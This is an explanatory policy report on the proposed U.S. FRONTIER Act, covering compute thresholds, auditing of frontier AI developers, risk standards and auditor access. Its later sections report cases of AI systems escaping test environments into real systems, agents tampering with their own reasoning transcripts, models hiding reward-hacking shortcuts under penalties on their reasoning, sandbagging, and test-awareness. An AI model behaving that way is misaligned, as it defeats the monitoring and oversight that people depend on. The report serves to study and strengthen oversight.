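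The bill directs the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise the compute threshold, since more small companies can reach it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today and developers halve that every year. In two years it would take 5 × 10^25, and the under secretary could not lower the threshold in response without a new act of Congress.

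IT之家 reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. That makes the proposal more credible, though a company with $1 billion to spend on AI can also afford the paperwork more easily than a startup.

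David Sacks, a venture capitalist, attacked the lower threshold in October. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Computing costs partly support his claim. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 cost about $14 million. Many startups can raise $14 million, and the price will fall.

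Sacks's objection applies only to a low threshold that covers every developer. If the threshold applied only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI, a startup with a $14 million model would be exempt. A large developer would have more of its models covered, but it would already have a framework, an auditor and people who write safety reports.

### Foreign developers and published weights

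The July text has no exemption for foreign companies. It applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the United States would have to publish the same report as an American one. The law would be harder to apply to a foreign laboratory that posts its model's weights online and does no other business with Americans, because a court would first have to decide whether the law covered it.

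Even a clear legal duty could be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. A fine of $1 million a day would put little pressure on a company with no American assets, and the under secretary couldn't easily check a claim that a model in a foreign data center took only 9 × 10^25 operations. An emergency order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That might include an American cloud company that hosted the model for the developer, but probably not one that had downloaded the weights and was running them on its own.

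Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, are not exempt. But the revenue test favors their developers in practice, because a laboratory that gives its models away may earn almost nothing from them. A laboratory could spend $2 billion on AI and publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, without being required to get an outside audit. An audit before release matters most for a model like this, because nobody can take the weights back.

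The bill is also unclear about whether someone who adapts an open-weight model "has trained" a frontier model. Suppose a ten-person startup uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a published model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The compute count includes the original training run, so the result looks like a frontier model. If the startup "has trained" it, the startup must publish a release report. If not, perhaps nobody is responsible for the new version, even if the startup has removed the safeguards.

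Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25. Congress could copy that rule, but removing a model's safeguards may take far less compute. A better version would also cover any modification meant to remove safeguards.

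The July text covers models below the compute threshold in only one case. An emergency order suspending a model would normally extend to modified copies of it and to any new model trained in substantial part on its outputs, whatever their size. The developer therefore couldn't get around the order by distilling the suspended model into a small one, though an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the weights could still legally distill it.

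### Testing what models can do

An alternative is to cover models with dangerous abilities. Many developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical knowledge create and use biological weapons. A tester might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it.

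Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. This test measures something much closer to the danger than an operation count does. It would also identify a small model with an unusually dangerous skill. But Congress or a regulator would still have to decide whether an increase of 15 percentage points was enough to justify covering the model, and a different group of novices might produce a different result.

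Timing is a bigger problem. A developer can work out the compute before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A law based only on capability wouldn't apply during training, when a developer should already be protecting the weights. It would also require an initial test to determine which developers must have their models tested. If developers ran that initial test themselves, the ones with the most to hide would decide whether the law applied to them. A regulator that tested every new model would waste most of its time on harmless ones.

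The tests are also getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are increasing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A fixed test written into a statute in 2027 could easily be useless by 2028.

Pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability, shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it to set common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. As a legal threshold, it would be better than compute at detecting a model that got more out of the same number of operations. But loss doesn't depend on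 reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, and models learn to write code and solve science problems at that stage. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their numbers to be comparable.

### Distance from the best model

A law could instead cover every model close to the state of the art, as Brundage and colleagues do when they include any system up to a year behind the best. A regulator might compare models using Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. If the best model scored 150 a year ago, the law would cover every model that scores at least 150 today. The threshold would rise as algorithms improve, without an amendment to the law.

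The drawback is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how good its competitors are. A model that can help build a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even if a dozen better models have pushed it out of the covered group. The approach works better for deciding where to look for new dangers than for deciding when an old model is safe. It also relies on public scores, which would miss the best model in the world if its developer hasn't released it. Developers near the line would also have a reason to do badly on the benchmarks.

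### Attaching the rules to the company

Because many safety problems come from how a company is run, a law could instead cover companies based on their AI spending and require them to manage the catastrophic risks of all their general-purpose models. Anthropic, for example, would have to report an incident even if the model involved had been trained with only 9 × 10^25 operations. Distillation and the details of how to count reinforcement learning would also matter much less.

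A spending test alone would also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker could spend $1 billion over three years on software for driverless cars, which might kill people but is very unlikely to help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The test would also miss a small company that found a far cheaper way to train a dangerous model. The July text already uses spending to decide how much a developer must do, but not to cover models below the compute line.

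### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is a good way to decide which models to examine first, although compute is a poor measure of danger. An auditor can check a developer's reported figure against the number of chips, how long they ran and how busy they were. A threshold also excludes nearly every company in the country without requiring them to test anything. However, a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

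A better rule would keep the compute threshold but close its worst gaps. It would cover every general-purpose model above 10^25 operations from developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, regardless of their revenue. For other developers, the threshold could stay at 10^26. The under secretary could raise or lower either threshold after public comment, and could designate a smaller model as covered if tests showed that it was dangerous. The developer should be able to challenge that designation in court, as it can a final emergency order.

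Designation would probably be rare, because nobody knows that a small model is dangerous until someone tests it. But under the July text, a small model wouldn't be covered even if a test proved it dangerous.

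## What would an independent audit of a frontier developer examine?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers and a continuing adequacy assessment of very large ones. To do either job properly, the reviewer would have to go into the company and check how well it manages its risks. That would mean testing models, but also reading network settings, interviewing engineers and finding out who can stop a release.

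### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, a licensed private assessor, called an IVO, judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists what each report must contain.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
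| How often | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Main finding | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework | Whether the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
| Problems | Material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness, and the corrective actions needed |
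| Management | Internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power | Governance policies and practices |
| Method | The methods and the kinds of information reviewed | The scope, period, materials and methods, and anything that limited the assessment |
| Independence | Names of the audit staff, procedures for conflicts of interest and any conflicts | A signed statement that the IVO has no conflicts |
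| Signature | The lead auditor certifies the results | A senior official certifies that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified and followed the rules |

Suppose a developer's framework promises only to "test for help with biological weapons before release", and the test is a 20-question quiz. If the developer ran the quiz, it passes the compliance audit, but it should fail an adequacy assessment because a quiz reveals little about whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. Another developer that promises four detailed studies and finishes three knows far more about its model than the first, but its auditor has to report a deviation.

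Compliance audits therefore give developers a reason to promise little. Minimum requirements from the under secretary could limit this incentive, but only if they specify what a framework must achieve as well as which topics it must cover.

There is still a decent case for holding companies to their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's law lets developers design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise and because a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective policies. A broken promise is also easier to prove than a bad judgment. If a developer skips a test because a competitor has just released a better model, a compliance auditor should be able to catch it.

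The two reviews overlap on compliance. The July text doesn't list compliance among the contents of an IVO's report, but the developer must later send the government a summary that includes the IVO's conclusion on whether the developer followed its framework. In practice, an IVO would have to check compliance too.

Adequacy assessments would also start much later. The licensing rules are due six months after enactment. If the under secretary took another three months to license the first IVO able to take on a client, a very large developer would then have a year to hire one, and the IVO would have up to six months to report. The first adequacy report could arrive 27 months after enactment, by which time the developer might have replaced every model it was selling when the bill became law.

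Representative Trahan's November revision could change either review.

### Four kinds of risk

The FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look at a wider range of harm, which they divide into four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as a customer using a model to carry out a cyberattack or a fraud;
- unintended behavior, such as an agent pursuing the wrong goal or permanently deleting important files;
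- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data; and
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

In each category, the auditor would judge the company by its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The categories covered every incident except those that did little harm or didn't involve frontier systems, such as accidents with driverless cars. This is good evidence that the categories cover the accidents that happen now, but it can't show that they cover catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

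The July text would cover the worst cases in the first three categories but almost nothing in the fourth. A chatbot might harm hundreds of lonely users one at a time without causing a single incident with more than 50 casualties. California's and New York's frontier laws also leave out the fourth category, according to Brundage and colleagues, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly includes it. Leaving it out of a law on catastrophic risk is reasonable, since the July text lets states regulate chatbots separately and auditors would already have plenty to do.

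### From the model's abilities to the release decision

An auditor would probably begin with dangerous capabilities. In its passage on private assessors, a question-and-answer sheet on the June draft (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer will already have tested for most of these, so the auditor's main job is to determine whether that testing was thorough enough.

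Suppose the developer reports that its model solved 3 of 20 hacking tasks. The auditor repeats the test with five attempts at each task instead of one, and the model solves 9. Both results are correct, but a real attacker would try more than once. The auditor should also ask for a list of every test the developer ran, in case it reported only the reassuring ones. A model may also do badly on purpose when it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for signs of this inside the model as well as in its answers.

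The audit would next examine the safeguards against misuse. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests and every attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who can try 500 times then has a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one request through. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Account closure is the more important safeguard here, so an auditor would need to test it as well as the filter, and check how easily a banned customer can open a new account.

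To examine unintended behavior, the auditor needs records of real work as well as tests. The auditor could take a random week of logs from the developer's own coding agents and look for cases where an agent went beyond its instructions. If the auditor finds 12 cases and the developer's monitoring flagged only 3 of them, the developer has a problem with both its agents and its monitoring.

To assess the security of the model weights, the auditor would find out who can copy them, whether those people need that access for their jobs, and whether anyone would notice a large transfer at night. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

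Internal use is harder to examine because the company may not have a complete list of it. Employees often use model versions with fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public product. Computing records can help the auditor find unlisted use. If the company's chips ran for 1 million hours and its listed projects account for 800,000, the auditor should ask about the other 200,000. The gap may be due to careless bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run. Under the July text, an IVO's assessment would have to cover catastrophic risks from internal use.

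Finally, the auditor has to find out who decides on a release. Framework documents usually name a committee or an executive, but the auditor should check this by tracing each of the last five releases from the test results to the decision. The auditor should establish whether the safety team's report arrived before the decision, whether anyone objected, and what happened after any objection. A safety chief who hasn't delayed a release in three years may work for a very careful company, or may have no power. Interviews with the people who wrote the test reports should help the auditor tell which.

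### Why not just test the model?

Testing a model is cheaper than auditing a company, and other people can check the results. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company's overall risk, and they describe four ways this can happen.

The auditor may examine the wrong model, because a developer's best-known chatbot may have excellent safeguards while a version for a business partner has hardly any.

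The system may also change after the test. If a developer connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter, the old results may no longer apply, even if the weights stay the same.

Parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may answer ten harmless-looking questions in separate conversations, and those answers together amount to the plan. Conversely, strict controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe to use.

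Finally, the company may have strong safeguards on its public service but poor security for its secrets, including the model weights. Those safeguards do not restrain a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to combine evidence about the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance, which they admit is hard. An audit of everything could easily become shallow, with the auditor reading policies about ten subjects and testing none of them. A sensible compromise is to choose a few important claims and follow each one through the whole company.

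### Checking one claim from start to finish

An audit would examine claims such as "Our test environment is cut off from the internet." Developers test a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets, often with its safeguards off, and an open internet connection can let it attack real systems.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

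By September, senators from both parties were also demanding information from OpenAI about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

Larch, the hypothetical developer whose model broke out of a test environment in May, is an example of how an auditor would check the claim. Suppose Larch rebuilt the environment in June and added the sentence to its framework, and the compliance auditor arrives in December.

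The auditor must first find out what the sentence means. Larch may have one test environment or twelve, and contractors may run some of them. "Cut off" may mean no connection at all, or a connection only to a short list of approved sites for downloading software. If Larch's security chief and its engineers give different answers, that disagreement is itself a problem.

Then the auditor needs a complete list of tests. Larch lists 540 test runs since June, but its computing records show 600. The other 60 are quick trials that an engineer ran on an ordinary development system. They deserve the most attention, because nobody had prepared that system for dangerous tests.

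For each run, the auditor wants the network settings from that day, because a diagram shows only what the designers intended and current settings show only that the environment is closed now. Larch's change log should show who changed a setting, when, and who approved it.

Checking only a sample of runs could miss a lot. If 40 of the 600 runs had an open connection, a random sample of 40 runs would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. A program that checks the settings and network traffic for all 600 would be better. The traffic records should come from equipment outside the test environment, since a capable model might be able to alter the records inside it.

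The auditor can also test the barrier directly. With Larch's permission, a harmless program inside the environment tries to contact a server the auditor controls. The attempt should fail, and someone at Larch should get an alarm. If it fails but nobody notices, the claim is true, but Larch might take nearly two weeks to discover a later breach, as OpenAI did with its escaped agents.

Interviews come last because by then the auditor knows what to ask. "How do you install software you need in the middle of a test?" is a more useful question than "Is the environment cut off?", which is easy to answer with a yes. One engineer explains that she opens a connection for a few minutes and closes it. The change log shows that in September she forgot to close it, and it stayed open for three days.

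The auditor finds that 29 of the 600 runs had internet access. These were 25 of the unlisted trials and 4 runs during those three days. The traffic records show no contact with another company's systems. The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework and recommends that Larch's software not start a test until it has confirmed that the connection is closed.

The auditor should also test what Larch's model does when the barrier fails. Anthropic's models carried on despite evidence that their targets were real. A tester could place similar evidence in a sealed environment and see whether the model stops and alerts someone. A model that reliably did so would give Larch some protection if an engineer made a mistake.

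The auditor found Larch's 29 open connections by comparing different teams' records and asking an engineer about her ordinary work. On its own, even a perfectly accurate test of the model's hacking ability could have missed all of them.

The July text wouldn't guarantee these checks. It requires a framework to cover nine topics, including the security of model weights but not the isolation of test environments. A compliance auditor would have to check Larch's claim only because Larch chose to put it in the framework. Larch could have avoided that check by leaving the claim out, as a more cautious lawyer might have advised. Representative Subramanyam wants to add rules on containing models, which could close this gap if they required developers to isolate dangerous tests and prove that they had done so.

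### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

A compliance auditor can compare what Larch did with what it promised, but an IVO needs another standard for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. The July text calls this "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and defines it as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the risk.

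The bill includes no method for comparing a benefit with a catastrophe. The obvious one is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and the IVO values each death at $13 million, close to the figures federal agencies have used to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost.

Expected loss = 1/10,000 × 1,000 × $13 million = $1.3 million

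A successful frontier model can earn that much in a few hours, so it would pass easily. Even a far more dangerous model could pass. If its benefits were worth $2 billion, it could have up to a 15 percent chance of killing 1,000 people before the expected loss matched the benefits, and few people would call that risk acceptable.

The definition does not require the IVO to avoid dollar values or to give extra weight to disasters. An IVO could choose to do either, but a developer could then argue that it was applying a stricter standard than Congress had set.

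For larger disasters, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose the same $2 billion model might help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The model fails if the chance is 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss is $13 billion, but passes if the chance is 1 in a million, which lowers the expected loss to $130 million. No existing test can distinguish between those probabilities, so two honest IVOs could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. A developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic one.

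The standard also seems to let developers skip cheap safeguards. For example, a $1 million safeguard might reduce the chance of 1,000 deaths from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, cutting the expected loss from $130 million to $13 million. But if the model's benefits are worth $2 billion, they outweigh the risk with or without the safeguard, so the bill, read literally, wouldn't require it. American courts often judge carelessness more sensibly, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent.

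The developer and its customers receive most of a model's benefits, while the people who might die in a pandemic may never have used it. The July text doesn't specify whether a company's profits count as benefits, or whether an IVO should subtract the benefits people could get from a similar model already on sale. If a rival's model does nearly everything the new one does, the new one may add little benefit to weigh against its risk.

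### The case for weighing benefits

Supporters of the bill have mostly defended its flexibility. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, praises it for setting "one public standard" and letting competing assessors improve their methods for applying it. Policy Gradients also supports keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. These are good arguments for not writing particular tests into law, but they would apply equally to a different standard.

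The better defense is that every useful technology carries some risk, and a regulator who looks only at the risk will block technologies that would save lives. Drug regulators approve medicines that kill a small number of patients because they save many more. If a model could speed up vaccine research enough to save 10,000 lives a year, refusing it because of a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths would be a terrible decision, since that risk amounts to an expected 0.1 deaths.

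A standard that weighs benefits against risks can also be strict when the potential disaster is large enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, or about $10 trillion at $13 million per life. Hardly any single model could have benefits large enough to justify that. An IVO that took even a small risk of human extinction seriously would have to demand very strong safeguards.

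The comparison with medicines has a weakness, though. Most of a drug's risk falls on patients who hope to benefit from it and can refuse it, and the regulator has trial results from thousands of people. A pandemic would affect everyone, and no trial can measure how likely a model is to cause one.

### Fixed risk limits and safety cases

A fixed risk limit applies regardless of a model's benefits. A regulator might require, for example, that a model have no more than a 1 in a million chance per year of causing an incident with 1,000 deaths. If the 1 in 10,000 chance in the first example were annual, that model would be a hundred times over the limit, however much revenue it earned. Aviation has a roughly similar rule, under which an aircraft maker must show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner is expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

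But aircraft engineers can count how often a pump or a sensor fails. AI developers have no comparable record for biological attacks, which also differ from mechanical failures because an attacker will deliberately look for the weakest safeguard. A limit of 1 in a million would therefore be more precise than any evidence for it. The limit would also exclude the vaccine model if that model's risk were above it, however many lives the model would save.

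A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can see where the argument is weak. Larch might argue that its hacking tests can't harm outsiders because the environment has no internet connection and because, if one opened by mistake, an alarm would stop the test. If each protection fails in 1 test out of 100, Larch might multiply the two rates and report a 1 in 10,000 chance that both will fail.

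That is correct only if the failures are independent. If one wrong setting can both open the connection and disable the alarm, the chance of both failing could be as high as 1 in 100. An auditor can find this mistake by reading the safety case and then checking the network settings, but not from the final figure alone.

The developer usually writes the safety case, so the case may leave out dangers the developer hasn't thought of or would prefer not to discuss. The auditor has to look for missing arguments as well as weak ones. A safety case also doesn't remove the need for a standard, because someone must still decide how much risk is "safe enough". Brundage and colleagues want research toward a safety case for a whole organization, which could connect the evidence about models, hardware and management.

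The best approach would combine these ideas. The developer would write a safety case, and the IVO would try to find fault with it. The risk would have to stay under a cap however profitable the model was, and even below the cap the developer would have to adopt any safeguard that cost little compared with the harm it would prevent. Benefits to the public could justify an exception to the cap, but the government should make that decision openly, because a private assessor has no authority to accept a risk of mass death on other people's behalf.

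Under the July text, the under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make every IVO publish its probability estimates and explain how uncertain they are. But the under secretary couldn't replace the benefit-against-risk standard with a cap, because the standard is part of the bill's definitions, which only Congress could change.

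## How much access does an auditor need, and how far can its findings be trusted?

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, claims that its newest model won't help anyone attack a hospital's computers. An auditor could spend an afternoon typing questions into the public chatbot, or several months reading training records and interviewing engineers. Either audit might conclude "we found no evidence against the claim", but the finding is far more trustworthy after months of work with good access.

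### What each kind of access adds

An auditor needs at least black-box access, which is the ability to send requests to the finished model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit requires this access because the answers are concrete evidence about the particular system. Querying works on a model of any design and exposes few of the developer's secrets. If Larch's auditor sends 1,000 requests for help with an attack and the model refuses 990, Larch has ten failures to look into.

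The 990 refusals are harder to interpret, because the model could lack the knowledge, have been trained to refuse, or be blocked by a separate filter. Testing a version without safeguards, like those CAISI often receives, helps the auditor tell these explanations apart. If that version produces a working plan, Larch's claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and the auditor should spend most of the remaining time trying to get around them.

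Giving auditors models without safeguards is risky. Testers were deliberately running Claude models without cyber safeguards when the models broke into real systems in 2026. In three of those incidents, the misconfigured test environment belonged to an outside evaluator, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An auditor who receives such a model therefore needs containment at least as good as the developer's.

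An auditor with access to the weights can change the model as well as question it. A few hours of extra training on hacking exercises might show what a thief could get a stolen copy to do. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a request are most likely to get past a refusal, while an outsider would have to guess. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network while it works, and might find that the model has recognized the hospital in a test scenario as fictional, even if its answer never mentions this.

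Training records show what the developer rewarded and penalized. If Larch trained the model to refuse the same 1,000 requests that the auditor later used, the 990 refusals are weak evidence of how it handles other requests. Documents and staff can reveal decisions. For example, Larch's safety team may have discovered in June that the filter fails on requests in Polish, and a manager may have put off the repair until after the release. A test in Polish would expose the flaw but not the manager's decision.

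Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to see inside a model and to know how the developer built and deployed it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious because stronger access carries more risk, and it considers when an audit needs that access. The two positions are compatible, since the access needed depends on what the audit is checking. Querying a model may be enough to check that a chatbot refuses rude requests, but it is far from enough to check that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its developer.

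An auditor may also get plenty of one kind of access and none of another. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the message board the agents had used. But they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't put that model back in the same situation to see whether it would do the same thing again.

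The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. A log stored where the agents couldn't access it would have been stronger evidence than these transcripts, however carefully METR read them.

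A newer arrangement could avoid some of these problems by placing outside evaluators inside the company before anything goes wrong. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators check specific claims, for example that monitoring software covers every internal use of a model and would detect an agent running out of control. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has announced a first pilot toward this with OpenAI.

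### What Google's training records revealed

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes.

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The case is part of the safety work introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent at the end. The frequency of words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent.

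The model wasn't behaving any better. Google reports, in a passage that appears in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the same period. If the number of shortcuts rose by that much, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

An auditor who judged progress by the written reasoning would have seen much less talk of shortcuts and might have reported an improvement. An auditor with the training records would have known that the penalty covered the reasoning, which is a good reason to distrust it. Google also had a comparable run without this pressure, where talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

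The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere. But the case shows that it's useful for auditors to ask for a list of what every reward and penalty applied to, including the model's reasoning. It's also useful to ask for copies of the model saved at different stages of training, because nobody can measure a change with only the finished model.

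Both requests would be hard to follow up at a company with thousands of training runs. An auditor with a few weeks might read the records of 20 and miss the one with the mistake. A program that searched all the runs for penalties on written reasoning would be much more likely to find it, provided the developer had recorded the settings accurately.

### What internal inspection can support

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), drawing on the institute's own pre-release testing, similarly finds that several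 properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, offers another source of evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from a team at Google DeepMind, describes a case in which it made failed tests useful again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognizing them and choosing the most ethical action. When researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

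That 8 percent doesn't measure how the model behaves with customers. The true rate on those tests could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because altering a model's internal activity might itself cause bad behavior. The result is still valuable to an auditor because it shows that the score of 0 percent was wrong. An auditor who could only query the model could not have made this check.

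Researchers can now also turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One copy describes in words a list of numbers from inside the model. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, which is possible only if the description carries much of the information.

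Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also had AI agents investigate a model with a deliberately planted fault. Agents that could use the method did better than those that couldn't, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Internal inspection might therefore help an auditor who has incomplete records of a model's training.

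But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. A description could contain an invented detail that doesn't affect the rebuilt numbers, and the auditor couldn't easily spot it. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods, and an outside auditor should do the same. Finding the planted fault was also easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows whether there is a fault.

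Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full explanation of how a model works, but Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that can help safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors on its products based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

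For now, an auditor can use internal inspection to find problems and to check whether a test result means what it seems to mean. If the tools show that Larch's model recognized a test, the auditor has good reason to redesign the test, but if they show nothing suspicious, the auditor still can't certify that the model has no hidden aims. Henry points out that even METR's 91-page report after the Hugging Face break-in didn't mention the model's internal activity.

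### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even when the auditor is honest and competent, a test with no failures doesn't show that a model will never fail. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. By the usual statistical convention, the auditor can rule out failure rates above 0.1 percent but not rates below it.

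There is a simple rule for this:

Highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

A failure rate of 0.1 percent is excellent if a failure means a clumsy translation, but it means a million failures if a billion people each use the model once. If a failure could help someone release a pathogen, an auditor might need to show that the model fails no more than once in a million uses, which would take about 3 million trials without a failure. With hour-long trials and 10,000 copies of the model running at once, that would take about 12 days. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would take 34 years.

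The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor who writes 30 requests and runs each 100 times has run 3,000 trials but tested only 30 situations. Auditors should therefore report the number of different situations tested as well as the number of trials.

The more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one use in 10,000 is of a kind the auditor didn't think to test, such as a conversation that lasts three weeks, and the model fails in half of those. A billion uses would produce 50,000 failures, but the auditor could run 3,000 or 3 million trials of other kinds and see none. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

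Testing is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because one failure proves that the model can fail, while thousands of successes only put an upper limit on how often it could. For very rare disasters, an auditor needs other evidence, such as a safeguard that would still work if the model misbehaved. If Larch's model can't reach the internet from its test environment, its failure rate in hacking tests matters much less to the hospital.

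### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a quick check from a deep investigation. The level indicates how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit with a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a developer is reckless.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company. At Larch, the audit might take a few weeks, and the auditor would largely have to trust that the model it tests is the one customers use and that Larch hasn't left out an embarrassing model. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

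At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company. The check of Larch's 600 test runs would fit here, because the auditor compared Larch's list with the company's computing records instead of accepting it. Checking every important safety claim this way would probably take months, and the auditor would still have to trust that nobody had forged the computing records. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

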